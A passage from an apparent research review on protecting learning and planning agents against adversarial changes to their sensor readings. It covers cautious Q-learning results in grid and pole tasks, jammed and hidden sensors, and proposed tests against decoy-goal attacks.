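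Learning agents can use a less drastic form of caution. The defence studied in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* keeps a set of possible states, like the consistency check above, but also allows for each reading to have been altered by a limited amount. For each action, it finds the lowest learned value across the set, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The table compares the average total reward under this rule with that of an ordinary agent that trusts its readings.

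| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Cautious, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Cautious, attacked | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 7.35 | −687 | −612 | −435 | 6.8 times as long |
| Grid with continuous positions | 4.08 | 3.67 | −18.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 times as long |
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 500 | 300 | 459 | 34 times as long |

On the 5 × 5 grid, where the agent loses 1 point per move, gains 10 at the gold and loses 10 at a bomb, the cautious agent does worse without an attack than with one. Its set of possible positions contains 3.6 cells on average with truthful readings, compared with 2.5 under attack. With truthful readings, some of these cells are often next to the bomb. The agent avoids every move that could be dangerous from any cell in the set, and in 70 per cent of these runs it wanders until the limit of 1,000 moves. The paper suggests applying the cautious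 rule only when the set is large or the best actions have similar values, but does not test this.

Most of the protection comes from the rule for choosing actions, not from training under attack. On the 5 × 5 grid, replacing the ordinary rule with the cautious one, while keeping the same learned values, improved the worst result in 89.6 per cent of 500 training runs. In the pole task, the cautious rule kept an existing network at the full score of 500 under two kinds of attack without retraining. A designer could therefore add the rule to an agent already in use, if the agent has enough time for each decision.

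The experiments also show that a weak test attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. On the 5 × 5 grid, attackers that could not see the cautious agent's set of possible cells reduced its average score to −159, while attackers that could see the set reduced it to −435. In the pole task, doubling the permitted change to the sensor readings reduced the average worst score to about 140 in a small test with two training runs.

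### Jammed sensors and hidden sensors

An agent that mistakes an attack for random sensor failures can fail even when it expects to succeed with certainty. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (Kulkarni, Han and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that chooses which sensors to query at each step and an attacker who can jam some of them. The agent treats missing answers as random failures and plans to reach its goal with probability 1. The attacker sees the true state and can work out what the agent believes.

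Suppose a robot waits at a junction until a sensor reading shows which way to go. If each query fails at random with probability 1/2, the robot almost surely gets an answer eventually, but if an attacker jams every query, the robot waits forever. Kulkarni and colleagues found the same pattern in a world with four states. An attacker who always jams the same sensor there keeps the agent moving among three combinations of state and belief, each of which the agent considers a certain win.

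The algorithm first finds all beliefs from which the agent thinks it is certain to succeed. It then solves the attacker's decision process over pairs of states and beliefs to find the pairs from which the attacker is certain to prevent success. A designer can use the result to decide which sensors to harden. The agent could also watch for patterns in the failures. At a failure rate of 1/2, ten failures in a row happen by chance only about once in a thousand attempts.

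An agent can also benefit from having a sensor the attacker doesn't know about. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent with one such hidden sensor. The first query reveals the sensor, and after a known delay the attacker can jam it too. If the delay is three moves and the agent needs reliable readings for its last three moves, it should use its other sensors to get within three moves of the goal before it queries the hidden one.

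Udupa and colleagues' algorithm first finds the situations from which the agent can reach its goal with probability 1 if it reveals the sensor immediately. It then looks for a strategy that is certain to reach one of these situations without the hidden sensor. They also prove that, before it reveals the sensor, an agent that aims to succeed with probability 1 gains nothing by departing from the behaviour the attacker expects.

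In the decoy problem, a hidden beacon would give the robot a reading that the adversary's alteration does not cover, and the robot's controller would differ from the one the adversary used to plan the attack. This protection ends if the adversary learns of the beacon, so an audit should assume the beacon is known. But if the adversary fixes the alteration before the run, the robot has no reason to delay using the hidden beacon, because the adversary can no longer react.

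### Tests against an optimal decoy alteration

Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences against an optimal alteration of sensor readings that leads the agent to a decoy goal. Rahmani and colleagues do not evaluate any defences. Fahim and colleagues cover all attacks in a defined class, but those attacks aim for an unsafe state and are not limited by a total budget. The attacks in the learning experiments aim to reduce the agent's reward, and they were found by learning or search, so stronger ones may exist.

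The 5 × 5 grid would be a good place to start, since its best alterations are known. An experimenter could make o₁ unalterable and recompute the highest misleading probability for each budget. A second test could give the robot a consistency check. Because the check has finitely many states, it can be made part of the controller's memory. The existing program can then compute the best attack against it. A robot that goes directly to the altered sensor gets there in two moves. The false readings that work there are o₂, o₃ and o₅, but a robot with a map would reject any of these that could not come from a cell within two moves of the start. Whether the attack still works therefore depends on where the other sensors are.
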